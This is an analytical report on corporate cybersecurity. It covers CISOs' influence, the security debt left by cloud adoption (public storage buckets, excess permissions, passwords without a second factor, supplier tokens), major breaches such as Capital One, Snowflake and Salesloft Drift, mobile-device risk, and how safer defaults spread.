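*'Cyber security is a dark art'* includes some of those missing voices. It appears to use the same interviews with CISOs and senior leaders as Da Silva's *Leviathan* study, so the two are not independent evidence. Da Silva, a practising CISO, conducted the interviews between October 2019 and July 2020. He and Jensen used professional contacts to recruit the participants from companies listed on a major stock market.

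One study found that specialist knowledge gave CISOs a superior position but also made them outsiders, and that companies often made them scapegoats when something went wrong. Because a CISO's standing depended on protecting the company from a threat, some acted in self-serving ways that the study calls "cyber sophistry". If fear of attack raises a CISO's standing, that would help explain why security budgets grew after well-publicised breaches. This dependence on threats also gives CISOs a reason to exaggerate them, which gives other departments a reason to discount their warnings.

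Changing who can speak to whom and who can give orders seems to help more directly. Moore and colleagues describe a typical CISO who asks the company to create a security oversight board with the chief executive, finance chief and CIO on it, which gives the CISO direct access to all three. *A Structuration Approach to Theorizing Cybersecurity Practice* (2026), which compares organisations in several countries, describes an Australian bank that removed a layer of middle management. The leader of its incident response team could then approach the heads of other areas without waiting for approval. In Indonesia, a CISO who ran both incident response and security governance could take command quickly. A technology risk manager in Malaysia, by contrast, worked within a clear formal structure but described the control that superiors had over juniors as "a power thing".

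These cases mostly concern responding to attacks. They do not show that the same people could have stopped a department from adopting a tool.

### Sidelined or promoted

Security teams did not know about many of the new systems, had little say in choosing them and usually gave way under pressure, which suggests that business departments sidelined them. Their budgets and board access support the opposite view, that their role grew. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026) also supports this second view. The CISOs, directors and regulators interviewed for it saw security as a core part of running an organisation and no longer just an IT matter.

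Both views can be correct because they concern different decisions. A department decides whether to start using a tool, often in an afternoon. Senior managers and the board decide how much to spend on security, usually once a year and with the latest breaches in mind. A CISO can therefore win a larger budget without having any say in which tools departments start using.

The view that security teams were sidelined has better support on the narrower question of whether they could prevent a risky deployment, because Verizon's respondents mostly gave in when pressured. The best counterargument is that a team with more money can buy tools to find unapproved systems and bring them under control later. That would give the team more influence, but only over systems already in use.

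The order of events fits the hypothesis, since departments were renting cloud services and employees were connecting phones years before board attention to security jumped. But losing the adoption decision probably did not itself bring security teams more money and access. Westby and the executives interviewed in 2015 credited news of breaches. If a company's departments adopted cloud tools but its industry had no widely reported breaches, its security team might have lost control without later gaining money and access.

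## The security debt cloud adoption left, and the breaches it caused

Cloud adoption left four main kinds of security debt. Staff opened storage to the public, gave software more access than it needed, relied on passwords without a second factor, and let outside suppliers hold access tokens, which work like spare keys to a company's systems. There is little evidence that unreviewed adoption caused the large breaches. In the best-documented one, at the US bank Capital One in 2019, management had approved the move to the cloud.

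### Storage open to the public

Amazon's S3 service keeps files in containers called buckets. Each bucket's web address includes its name, so anyone who guesses the name can check whether the bucket exists and, if it is public, see a list of its files. A private bucket returns an error message.

New buckets were already private by default in 2013, so a public bucket usually meant that someone had changed a setting. Suppose a web page can't load its pictures from a bucket, so a developer gives everyone access to it. A year later, a colleague saves a backup of the customer database in the same bucket. Neither meant to publish customer records. Will Vandevanter, a researcher at the security company Rapid7, thought accidents like this were likely, and told Prince (2013), in *Amazon S3 Users Exposing Data to Public Due to Bad 'Bucket' Settings*, that he could imagine users exposing a bucket while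 trying to fix something else.

One of Amazon's settings was also easy to misread. *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) explains that customers could open a bucket to "authenticated users", which meant anyone with an Amazon cloud account, not just the customer's own staff. In 2017 the security company UpGuard found that Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, had used this setting on a bucket of customer records. Dow Jones said 2.2 million customers were affected. The records were exposed, but there is no public evidence that criminals copied them.

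Attackers did exploit an open bucket at the *Los Angeles Times* in February 2018. The bucket held files for one of the newspaper's websites, and its settings let strangers view and change them. The attackers added code that used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. It is not publicly known in either case whether anyone had reviewed the bucket.

Three research teams tried to measure how common public buckets were. Vandevanter describes Rapid7's scan in Help Net Security's *Thousands of Amazon S3 buckets left open exposing private data*. Continella and his co-authors ran a much larger scan five years later, and Cable and colleagues extended the search to Google and the Chinese provider Alibaba in *Stratosphere*.

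| Scan | Providers | Buckets found | Public buckets | Share public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Amazon | 12,328 | 1,951 | 16% |
| 2018 | Amazon | 240,461 | 34,145 | 14% |
| 2019 to 2021 | Amazon, Google, Alibaba | About 2.1 million | About 173,000 | 8% |

Two of these shares differ from figures in the papers. The introduction to the 2018 paper gives 11%, but its results table gives 14%. The *Stratosphere* paper reports 13%, but 173,000 is about 8% of 2.1 million. The paper's permission counts imply a share of about 9% for Amazon alone.

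The teams looked in different places, so the falling share does not show that companies got better at closing their buckets. No public list of buckets exists, so each team could test only the names it found or guessed. Rapid7 tried the names of large companies with endings such as "-backup", but most of its buckets came from links found by an internet-wide crawl. Such a crawl favours buckets that serve public websites, and about 60% of the files in the open buckets were images.

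In 2018, a little over half of the buckets were found by guessing names, mostly single English words, sometimes with a letter added or removed. Nearly all the rest came from records of internet address lookups, which show the names that people's computers have requested. Cable and colleagues also relied heavily on such records, then trained software on the real bucket names to guess similar ones, much as password crackers learn from leaked passwords.

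The choice of names to guess matters because Cable and colleagues found that vulnerable public buckets were twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names. They argue that the 2018 method missed many vulnerable buckets because it concentrated on very short names. That criticism is only partly fair, because they had to rebuild the guessing program without its original settings. Over 99% of the valid names their version found had three or four characters, while combinations that short accounted for about 4% of the guessed buckets in the original study.

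Some buckets are public on purpose. After the Dow Jones exposure, Amazon emailed every customer with a public bucket and asked them to check that they had meant to allow public access. AUSCERT (2018), an Australian incident response team, quotes the email, in which Amazon acknowledged good reasons for public access, such as hosting a website or offering files for download.

The more useful measure is therefore the share of public buckets that held something sensitive, which Cable and colleagues estimated at 10.6%, or about 18,000 buckets. That is just under 1% of all the buckets they found. They judged this from file names, without opening the files, so some of the "database backups" may have been harmless test data. The list still included passports at a travel agency and internal documents at a US defence contractor. Buckets that strangers could change are harder to excuse than buckets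 they could only read, and the 2018 scan found 6,599 that strangers could change, or 2.7% of its total.

Many owners did not fix the problem even after a warning. Well-meaning strangers had left warning files in 4,769 of the public buckets, and 46% of the owners kept uploading files anyway. When Cable and colleagues reported ten of the worst exposures, they got six replies, and five of the buckets stayed public. The researchers also set up deliberately vulnerable buckets. Strangers began probing these within a day, but Amazon took four months to send a warning.

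### Software with too much access

Cloud software gets permission to read and change data through a non-human identity, an account that a program uses instead of a person. For example, a program that shrinks photographs in one folder should only be able to read and write in that folder. A developer may need an afternoon to find the exact permissions, because the program fails each time one is missing. The developer can instead get it working in a minute by giving it access to all the company's storage.

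The extra access does no harm until an intruder takes over the program and can do everything the program can. Until then, people have little reason to remove it, because complaints about permissions are almost always that software has too few.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security software, examined more than 680,000 cloud identities at about 200 organisations in 2022 and reported that 99% had permissions they had not used for 60 days. That figure overstates the danger, because it counts an account with one spare permission the same as one that can read every customer record, but it suggests that almost nobody trims permissions to the minimum. Trimming is difficult in Amazon's system, where Cable and colleagues counted over 100 separate storage permissions, compared with 14 in Google's.

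The Capital One theft shows what such permissions can lead to. According to the FBI's criminal complaint of July 2019, a former Amazon engineer found a misconfigured firewall on a Capital One server that she could reach over the internet. She sent it a command that returned the credentials of the role, or non-human identity, attached to the firewall. She then used the role to list the bank's storage buckets and copy their contents. According to the complaint, the role could reach more than 700 buckets, although it never needed to list them in normal business.

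Capital One's firewall could read credit card applications, though it had no obvious need to do so to filter traffic. The bank acknowledged that the intruder's access also let her decrypt data, so encryption did not help. She copied the data in March 2019, and the bank found out in July, when a stranger emailed to say that some of it seemed to be on a public website.

Capital One said the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The stolen data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined the bank $80 million in 2020, and the bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action. The fine and settlement together come to about $2.50 per person affected, excluding what the bank spent on its own investigation and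 repairs.

The regulator's order concerns Capital One's own programme to move its operations to the cloud, which began around 2015, not a system that one department adopted without the security team's knowledge. The regulator found that the bank had no effective process for assessing the risks before the move. Its internal auditors missed many weaknesses, and the board failed to hold managers to account for some of those the auditors did find. Capital One had therefore approved the move centrally but without an adequate review, which can produce the same result as shadow IT.

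### Passwords without a second factor

Older office systems usually sat inside the company's network, so a thief with a stolen password still had to get into that network. Anyone can open a cloud service's login page, so if the service asks only for a password, a thief who has stolen one can log in.

Large companies usually link cloud services to a central login system that requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone. A department that signs up for a service on its own will probably create separate passwords instead. Staff will reuse some of these passwords from other accounts, and the passwords may keep working after people leave, because the company can't close accounts it doesn't know about.

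Criminals have a large supply of stolen passwords. They collect some of them with infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers. Verizon's annual breach report, the *2025 DBIR* (2025), examined infostealer logs and found that 46% of the infected computers with company logins were not managed by a company. Most of these were probably employees' own machines. The report also found that 54% of the organisations ransomware gangs named as victims in 2024 had their web domains in collections of stolen credentials. This makes it plausible that the gangs used those passwords in some of these attacks, but does not prove it.

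Accounts without a second login factor remained common, even the most powerful ones. Kiteworks, which sells data security products, reports that, in Verizon's 2026 data, 37% of outside suppliers had at least one administrator account without a second factor on rented cloud infrastructure.

From April 2024 a thief exploited this weakness at many companies that used Snowflake, a service for storing and analysing large sets of data. Snowflake offered a second factor but did not require one. Without needing to break into Snowflake itself, the thief used custom software to try stolen passwords on customers' accounts, then copied their data and demanded money.

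Mandiant, Google's incident response business, counted about 165 organisations as potential victims. Verizon reports that about 80% of the accounts the thief used had credentials that had already leaked. Mandiant traced some of these credentials to malware infections as far back as November 2020. In those cases the customer had not changed the stolen password for more than three years, and changing it would have stopped this thief.

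The US phone company AT&T, one of the victims, reported in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the thief had copied records of calls and texts for nearly all its wireless customers, mostly from a six-month period in 2022. The records showed who had contacted whom but not what they said. AT&T told the regulator it did not expect a material effect on its finances, and it later agreed to pay $28 million to settle customers' claims over the theft. Nobody seems to have published a total for all 165 organisations.

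A department at AT&T is unlikely to have put the records of almost every customer on Snowflake without the company's knowledge. For most of the other victims, there is no public evidence either way. Some of their accounts may well have been department projects, since a marketing or finance team might buy a data analysis service for itself. But the security of every account depended on requiring a second factor at login, which Snowflake had left optional. Snowflake has since pushed customers towards safer choices. A reviewer could have stopped the theft by insisting on a second factor, but not by approving the service and leaving the setting alone.

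### Access tokens that suppliers hold

Cloud services are more useful when they can exchange data. Suppose a marketing manager connects a website chat tool to the company's customer database. She clicks "Allow", and the tool's supplier receives a token. The tool can then use the token to open the database without her password or second factor, and the token may keep working after she leaves the company.

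Many tokens are long-lived credentials, which stay valid until someone revokes them. A thief who steals one from the supplier gets the same access to the database as the chat tool. The thief can then take the company's data even if the company's own logins are secure.

There seems to be no good count of how many such tokens suppliers hold. The closest evidence concerns keys and tokens that developers accidentally publish on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Verizon found that the median time to fix a leak there was 94 days after discovery. If organisations take three months to replace a key they know is public, they are probably slower to replace one that a supplier seems to be keeping safe.

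The largest known theft of supplier tokens came in August 2025. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, owned a website chat tool called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. Salesloft later said, based on Mandiant's investigation, that the intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June. From there the intruder reached Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens customers had given Drift.

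Between 8 and 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Six days later, Google published its findings and attributed the theft to a group it calls UNC6395 (Foulger, 2026, *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*). Google's analysts told reporters that more than 700 organisations might be affected. No reliable figure exists for the total cost.

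The intruder also searched the stolen data for more passwords and keys. Customers often paste these into support requests, which were stored in Salesforce. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 104 of its own access tokens in its stolen data and replaced them all. One supplier's weak security had exposed keys to systems unrelated to chat.

Google and the security company Zscaler were among the other victims. These companies employ large security teams, so a lack of security staff probably doesn't explain the theft. Cloudflare publicly accepted responsibility for its choice of tools, which suggests it regarded Drift as a company tool rather than one employee's experiment. But that doesn't show that anyone reviewed the connection between Drift and Salesforce before a sales team switched it on.

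Limiting that connection to approved internet addresses could have helped. Okta, which sells login systems, reported that the intruder tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. A security team can set this kind of limit if it knows about the connection in time.

Other tokens come from individual employees. Nudge Security (2026), which sells software for finding such connections, describes a breach at the web hosting company Vercel through a token one employee had granted. Granting a token, like connecting a phone to work email, usually triggers no review.

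### The growing share of breaches that involve a third party

The share of breaches involving a supplier or other outside company rose from 15% in the 2024 edition of Verizon's report to 30% in the 2025 edition and 48% in the 2026 edition. Any change of definition probably explains little of this rise.

The big change in definition came at the start, when Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) introduced a deliberately broad measure of third-party breaches. It covers attackers who get in through a business partner, data stolen from a supplier storing it, and software updates that attackers have tampered with. It also covers breaches through flaws in software the victim bought, which many people would not call third-party breaches. Verizon applied the new measure to the previous year and got 9%, so the wider definition alone does not explain the rise to 15%.

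The later editions appear to use much the same measure. According to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), Alex Pinto, who leads Verizon's research, said in a webinar that the 30% included software flaws. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists three categories in the 2026 edition, and a flaw in a supplier's product still counts. But the dataset grew from 10,626 breaches in the 2024 edition to more than 22,000 in the 2026 edition, and Verizon warns that the organisations contributing cases change over time.

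Software flaws could account for much of the recent rise in the third-party share of breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) found that attackers first got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, excluding cases of employee error and misuse, up from 20% in the 2025 edition. As a share of all breaches, that is a rise from roughly 16% to 28%. If all those flaws were in bought software, they would explain about 12 points of the 18-point rise in the third-party share. The true contribution is probably smaller, because some organisations write their own software.

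The measure also doesn't show who was at fault. TechTarget cites the Snowflake thefts as a third-party breach, although the thief used customers' own passwords. So the rise from 15% to 48% is good evidence that organisations depend more on their suppliers' security, but it can't show how much harm came from cloud security debt, let alone from skipped reviews.

### What skipped reviews added

Even if every cloud service since 2006 had gone through a security review before anyone used it, software would probably still have had too many permissions. Reviewers mostly see a system before launch, but developers add permissions later, when something stops working. Capital One's central programme had this weakness on a very large scale.

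Security reviews would not have prevented many of the public buckets, because a developer may open a bucket to make her pictures load a year after the system passed its review. A safer default would have prevented more of these mistakes than an extra review, and Amazon eventually changed its defaults.

Reviews would probably have helped most with passwords, because a security team that knows about a service can connect it to the company's central login. They would have helped less with tokens, because a company that wants its chat tool to see its customer database has to give the supplier some form of access, whoever approves it. But reviewers can limit which data a token opens and where it can be used from, and they can reject tools that aren't worth the risk.

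This is a judgement about likely effects, since nobody seems to have compared breach rates for reviewed and unreviewed cloud services. The famous cases are also a poor sample. Capital One and AT&T are large companies that had to answer to regulators and courts, so their failures were documented. If the marketing department's $50 tool leaks a mailing list, there may be no investigation. The lack of clear evidence of a skipped review in three large breaches therefore doesn't show that skipping reviews was safe.

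Skipped reviews may have done more harm by making weaknesses last longer than by creating them. If a company adds ten weaknesses a month and removes 8% of the existing ones each month, the total levels off at 125. If half of the new weaknesses are instead in services the security team doesn't know about, they might disappear at only 2% a month, mostly because someone happens to cancel the service. The total would then level off at about 310, with 250 in the unknown services. The company would have two and a half times as many open weaknesses without making any more mistakes.

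## Why phones caused less damage than feared

Security professionals expected employees' phones to become a major route for stealing company data, but this mostly did not happen. Smartphones came with protections that most office computers lacked, and attackers had easier ways in. The largest documented cost was more than $3 billion in fines that US regulators imposed on financial firms because their staff had done business in private messages that the firms never recorded.

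### What security professionals expected

By 2010, phones were among security professionals' top concerns. That autumn, (ISC)2 (2011), which certifies these professionals, sponsored a survey of 10,413 of them. *Schwartz On Security* reports that 66% named mobile devices as a top concern, second to application flaws at 73%. The study concluded that mobile security could be the "single most dangerous threat" to organisations for the foreseeable future.

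The worry remained two years later. *The 2013 (ISC)2 Global Information Security Workforce Study* (Suby, 2013) surveyed 12,396 professionals in late 2012, and 78% considered devices owned by employees or business partners a significant risk. Even so, 53% said their organisation allowed such devices on its network. Suby's explanation was that companies could choose whether to use cloud services, whereas personal phones were "cast upon" them.

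These surveys measure concern, and (ISC)2 had some interest in finding it because it sells training and certificates. Gartner (2014) went further, predicting that by 2017 the focus of endpoint breaches (break-ins through the devices people work on) would shift to tablets and smartphones. It also predicted that 75% of mobile breaches through 2017 would come from badly configured apps, for example when an employee moves company files through a personal cloud account.

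Gartner did not define "focus", so nobody can judge strictly whether its first forecast was right. But there is no public evidence that the later thefts from Capital One, Snowflake's customers or Salesloft started on a phone.

### What Verizon found in 2015

Verizon's *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report* covered 2,122 confirmed breaches and concluded that attackers rarely used mobile devices to get in. Verizon had seen the same in earlier years, but this time it also checked about six months of data from its own mobile network. It first found hundreds of thousands of infected Android phones, but most had adware, which shows advertisements and often collects personal details. Excluding adware, the report found that an average of 0.03% of the tens of millions of smartphones on the network carried serious malicious code each week.

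That percentage is almost certainly wrong. Even if the network had only 10 million phones, 0.03% would be 3,000 a week, but the scale on the report's chart of serious infections stops at 150. Marc Spitler, who co-wrote the report, said in iTnews' *Mobile security threat 'overstated': Verizon* that the figure was equivalent to "around 100 devices per week". A news story, *Mobile security mostly a nonissue at the moment, Verizon says* (2015), quotes a different version of the passage, which gives 100 smartphones a week and doesn't include the 0.03%. Dark Reading's *Verizon DBIR* (2015) pairs the 100 phones with a rate of 0.68%, but that was another company's estimate for all unwanted software.

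The count of about 100 fits the chart, so the true rate was at most 0.001%. Someone may have caused the error by converting a fraction to a percentage twice. A hundred phones out of 33 million is 0.0003%, and multiplying by 100 again gives 0.03%. This is a guess, but 33 million fits "tens of millions".

The security team at a company with 10,000 phones would have about three seriously infected phones to deal with in a typical week at a rate of 0.03%, but only about one every ten weeks at 0.001%.

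According to IBM, two years of research by the security company Damballa, released the same month, similarly found that mobile malware was about as rare as a lightning strike. Verizon's Mobile Security Index reports much higher compromise rates, but those presumably include many problems other than malware.

### The protections that came with the phone

Suppose the sales representative who connected her phone to work email in 2009 installs a free torch app that is really designed to steal email. On an office computer of that time, such a program could have opened her saved messages, because programs normally ran with all of their user's access, as an AI agent on a laptop usually does today.

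A phone's operating system isolates each app. A torch app, for example, has its own storage area and cannot open the mail app's files. If it needs the owner's contacts or location, it has to go through the operating system, which can block the request. Android isolated apps from its first phones in 2008, and Apple isolated outside developers' apps when it first allowed them in July of that year. An app can still misuse whatever the owner lets it see. ATM Marketplace's *Gartner* (2014) describes how owners can also remove the isolation by "jailbreaking" an iPhone or "rooting" an Android phone, which unlocks restricted functions.

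App stores made it less likely that she would install the torch app. Apple's store opened in July 2008, and Apple reviewed each app before releasing it. An ordinary iPhone could not install apps from anywhere else, except those a company distributed to its own staff. Google's store opened that October and did not review apps before release. Google announced automatic scanning in 2012 and human review in 2015, but Android owners could still install apps from other sources.

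Neither store's controls were perfect. FireEye, a security company that contributed to Verizon's 2015 report, counted 1,400 iPhone apps that avoided Apple's review by using the process meant for companies' internal apps. But it also found that 96% of mobile malware targeted Android, the platform with the looser rules.

Remote wiping lets a company erase a lost phone. If an employee leaves her phone in a taxi and calls the help desk, a technician can send an erase command through the mail server. The phone deletes its contents the next time it connects, so a thief can block the command by keeping the phone offline. Microsoft added remote wiping to its Exchange mail server in 2005, and the iPhone supported it from 2008 and Android from 2010. The early version erased everything on the phone, which gave employees a good reason not to report a loss. From late 2014, Android could keep work apps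 in a separate profile, which a company could erase without deleting anything else.

Device management makes email access depend on the state of the phone. The company's server sends the phone a list of rules, such as a passcode of at least six digits and encrypted storage. The phone applies them and reports back, and the server withholds email if the phone does not comply. Exchange could do a basic version of this in 2005, and Apple added much fuller remote management to the iPhone in 2010. By about the end of 2014, Microsoft's management service could block email on any phone that was not enrolled or broke the rules.

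Employees had a reason to cooperate, because they could not use their phones for work email until they accepted the rules. But enforcement relied on the phone to report accurately. Early iPhones reported to Exchange servers that they encrypted their storage when they did not. After Apple corrected this in September 2009, some owners of older iPhones could no longer connect to their company's server.

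Adoption was far from complete five years after the first iPhone. These are the shares of respondents in Suby's survey who said their organisation used each measure in late 2012.

| Protection | Share using it |
|---|---|
| Encryption | 64% |
| Remote lock and wipe | 53% |
| Device management | 50% |
| Enforced PIN codes | 44% |
| Mobile anti-malware software | 31% |
| Separate secure area for work data | 20% |

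The share among all companies was probably lower. Forty-three percent of the respondents worked for organisations with at least 10,000 employees, and several respondents could have worked for the same one. The 2010 survey had seemed more reassuring. Business Wire's *Latest Technologies Straining Cyber Security Staffs Study Warns* reports that nearly 70% had policies and technology in place for mobile devices, but a respondent could have said yes with a written policy and very little else.

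Device management explains little of the low malware count, because serious infections were rare across Verizon's whole network, which included millions of private phones that no company managed. App isolation and store review were secure defaults that protected every phone unless its owner removed them. Device management probably helped more with lost phones and weak passcodes, which infection counts don't measure.

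### Whether attackers had easier targets

*Mobile security mostly a nonissue at the moment, Verizon says* argues instead that criminals had easier targets. It compares phones with payment cards. Europe had moved to chip cards, so criminals concentrated on the United States, which still used magnetic stripes.

There is good evidence that office computers and servers were easy targets. In Verizon's data on successful attacks through known software flaws, 99.9% of the flaws had been public for more than a year when attackers used them. Dark Reading reports that 11% of people who received phishing emails clicked on the attachments. Attackers who could break in these ways had little reason to develop attacks on phones.

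If phones caused less damage because attackers had easier targets, attackers should move to phones once companies secure those targets. This has not been tested, because companies have not done so. In its 2026 report, Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier.

A related explanation, which IT Business Edge's *Verizon on Mobile Security Threats* attributes to Verizon, is that phones held little data. This was already becoming less true by the time of Gartner's *Mobile Security Threats and Trends 2015* (2015), in which the analyst Dionisio Zumerle described doctors who handled patient data on tablets and brokers who exchanged sensitive information on smartphones. Still, one phone holds one person's messages, while the Capital One thief copied data on more than 100 million people. A phone is therefore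 a poor target for bulk theft, but not for spying on a particular chief executive. Governments have used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, to break through the protections on the phones of journalists and politicians. Such attacks are serious for the victim but too rare to show up in Verizon's count.

The gap between iPhones and Android phones suggests that the platform also mattered. Both held similar data and used the same network, but most of the suspicious activity Verizon saw on iPhones was failed attacks designed for Android. However, criminals may have preferred Android because it had more users worldwide. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

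A third possibility is that phones did cause breaches and nobody noticed. Fortune (2015) asked Lookout, which sells mobile security software, about the conflict between Verizon's findings and its own report of a much bigger problem. Lookout's Kevin Mahaffey pointed out that Verizon's data came mostly from breaches its investigators had been called in to clean up. This is a fair objection to the breach cases, and Verizon acknowledged that "bias undoubtedly exists" in its sample (SecurityWeek, *Verizon 2015 DBIR*, 2015). The objection is weaker for the network data, which did not depend on anyone calling an investigator. But a carrier can only count malware it recognises, and it may miss phones that mostly use Wi-Fi.

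Lost phones are the most likely source of undercounting in the breach data. If a phone with a customer list is left in a taxi, usually nobody can confirm that an outsider obtained the data, so Verizon would not count the loss as a breach. Gartner named physical loss and misuse of apps as the two main causes of data loss on mobile devices in 2015, so the damage from phones was probably greater than the breach data show.

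### Business in private messages

US securities firms must keep records of their business communications so that regulators can check later who said what. If a banker discusses a deal with a client on WhatsApp because the client prefers it, the messages are on two private phones and the bank has no copy. If a regulator asks for the bank's records two years later, the discussion will be missing.

In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, penalised JPMorgan over employees' use of text, WhatsApp and personal email to discuss business. Its securities business admitted that this had happened often from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The practice was firm-wide and not hidden, and managing directors and senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules took part.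 The two agencies then turned to the rest of the industry.

| Date | SEC penalties | CFTC penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | $125 million, JPMorgan | $75 million, JPMorgan |
| September 2022 | More than $1.1 billion, 16 firms | More than $710 million, 11 institutions |
| August 2023 | $289 million, 11 firms | $260 million, 4 institutions |

The SEC went on to charge smaller firms, including 26 that agreed in August 2024 to pay a total of about $393 million. By the end of September 2024, it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties. Including CFTC penalties, the total passed $3 billion, more than ten times what Capital One paid in its fine and class action settlement combined.

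The comparison shows what the firms paid, not the harm done. The penalties were for missing records and do not mean that anyone stole client data. No one can say how much misconduct the missing messages would have revealed.

Technical controls did not help much here. App isolation, which keeps a malicious app away from company mail, also keeps a bank's archiving software away from messages in WhatsApp. A phone could pass every device management check while its owner discussed a bond sale in a private chat. Many of the firms already prohibited such chats, but the ban had little effect when supervisors ignored it too. Gartner's second forecast, about the misuse of ordinary apps, was closer to these cases than its forecast about breaches, although Gartner meant data leaks.

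### Deception by text and voice

Phones also gave criminals more ways to deceive employees. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release, puts the success rate of fake texts and calls 40% above that of phishing emails. The figure comes from simulations rather than real attacks. Companies send harmless fake messages to their own staff and count how many people fall for them.

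Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives underlying median rates of 2% for texts and calls and 1.4% for emails, or 20 out of 1,000 employees instead of 14. The text and voice result rests on only 35 campaigns, and Verizon's team wrote that it had "struggled to find companies" that ran them. Some of the data came from Keepnet, which sells phishing simulations. The tests may also have differed in how convincing they were, so the gap may not be due to the phone alone.

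A phone call can do great damage. According to Help Net Security, the September 2023 breach at the casino company MGM Resorts started with a ten-minute call to the help desk and cost an estimated $100 million. Attackers first got in through pretexting, where they win someone's trust with an invented story, in 6% of all the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, and through phishing in 16%. Pretexting often happens by voice but can also happen by email.

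Little of this came from letting employees use their own phones. The MGM caller needed the help desk to believe him, and he could have called it just as easily from a company-owned desk phone.

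## How central control returned, how long it took and whether it helped

Companies regained some control over cloud services when suppliers made safe settings the default, when staff had to use a common login, and when governments required approval before use. All of this was slow. Amazon launched its storage service in 2006 but did not block public access to all new storage by default until 2023, and left existing storage unchanged. Organisations that run IT centrally seem to have fewer breaches, but there is little evidence that requiring a separate board to approve each change makes systems safer.

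### Amazon's second lock

Amazon's storage buckets have always been private by default, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*, but changing one setting was enough to make one public. In 2018 Amazon added a second safeguard, Block Public Access. If a developer tries to make a bucket public while the block is on, Amazon rejects the change with an error message. To make the bucket public, the developer must first remove the block, which requires a separate permission.

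A security team can keep that permission for itself and switch on the block for a whole company account. Developers then have to ask the team for a public bucket but can still create private ones without a review. Unlike an approval gate, the block also protects buckets the team doesn't know about.

At first companies had to switch the block on themselves. Amazon later made it the default for buckets that people create through its website, and on 27 April 2023 it finished extending the default to buckets that software creates. By then the service was 17 years old, and Amazon had offered the block for more than four years.

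The new default does not cover buckets created before April 2023, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025). A customer database exposed in 2016 would have stayed exposed until its owner restricted access. Amazon presumably left old buckets unchanged because blocking public access to all of them would have broken websites that used public buckets on purpose.

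### How fast companies protected their systems

The best record of what companies did next comes from Datadog, a monitoring and security software company that takes technical measurements of its customers' cloud systems every year. But companies that pay for monitoring are probably more careful than average. The sample also grew from more than 600 organisations in 2022 to thousands in 2023, so some of the change between those years may come from the new customers.

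Besides storage, Datadog tracked an Amazon service that gives programs on a rented server temporary credentials for the server's role. A program gets the credentials by sending a request to an address inside the server. With the original version, an attacker can trick a web application into making that request, as happened at Capital One. The safer version, IMDSv2, requires the program to fetch a token first, which an attacker usually can't trick an application into doing. Amazon released IMDSv2 in 2019, but for years companies had to enforce it server by server.

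The figures below come from Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022), Datadog (2023), Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) and Tafani-Dereeper.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckets with the public access block | Not given | 73% | 79% | Levelling off |
| Buckets open to the public | 2% | 1.5% | 1.48% | Not given |
| Servers enforcing IMDSv2, average per organisation | Not given | 25% | 47% | Not given |
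| Servers enforcing IMDSv2, all servers together | 7% | 21% | 32% | About half |

The share without protection is the security debt. For buckets it fell from 27% to 21% in a year. If it kept falling at the same pace, the time it would take to halve is:

half-life = ln 2 ÷ ln(27 ÷ 21) = 0.693 ÷ 0.251 = 2.8 years

For servers, the average organisation's unprotected share fell from 75% to 53%, which gives a half-life of 2 years.

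Both figures were poor predictors. With a half-life of 2.8 years, the block would have covered about 84% of buckets by 2025, but Tafani-Dereeper reports that adoption was leveling off.

The two-year figure counts a small organisation as much as a large one. If one company enforces the safer service on all ten of its servers and another enforces it on none of its 990, the average is 50%, but only 1% of the servers are protected. Across all servers in Datadog's data, the unprotected share fell only from 79% to 68%, a half-life of 4.6 years. Customers with many servers were evidently slower than those with few.

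The pace then picked up, and between 2024 and 2025 the half-life for all servers was a little over two years. Amazon had made enforcement easier. In late 2022 it let the standard software image for a new server include the safer setting, and in March 2024 it let customers make that setting the default for all their new servers in a region.

### New systems can hide old ones

The unprotected share can fall, even by half, without anyone fixing an old system. Suppose a company has 100 buckets and 27 of them lack the block. Over the next year it creates 29 more, all with the block on by default. The unprotected share falls from 27% to 21%, which matches the drop that Datadog measured, but the company hasn't fixed or retired any of the 27 unprotected buckets.

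Datadog does not report how many buckets its customers added, so the true retirement rate can't be calculated from these figures. The server data suggest it was low. In Datadog's 2024 data, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced the safer service, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. A year earlier, 21% of all servers had enforced it. If owners had fixed their old servers, more than 21% of those still running should have enforced it by 2024. Companies probably replaced their well-run servers often and left the neglected ones alone.

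Most of the neglected servers would have been easy to fix. Datadog found that only 32% of all servers had the original version switched off, although 70% had used only the safer version in the previous two weeks. The owners of that 70% could have switched off the original without breaking anything.

The share of buckets that were actually public hardly changed either, going from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48% in 2024, while the share with the block rose by six points. Most of the newly protected buckets were therefore probably private already. The block usefully guards them against a future mistake, but it does nothing for a database that is already exposed.

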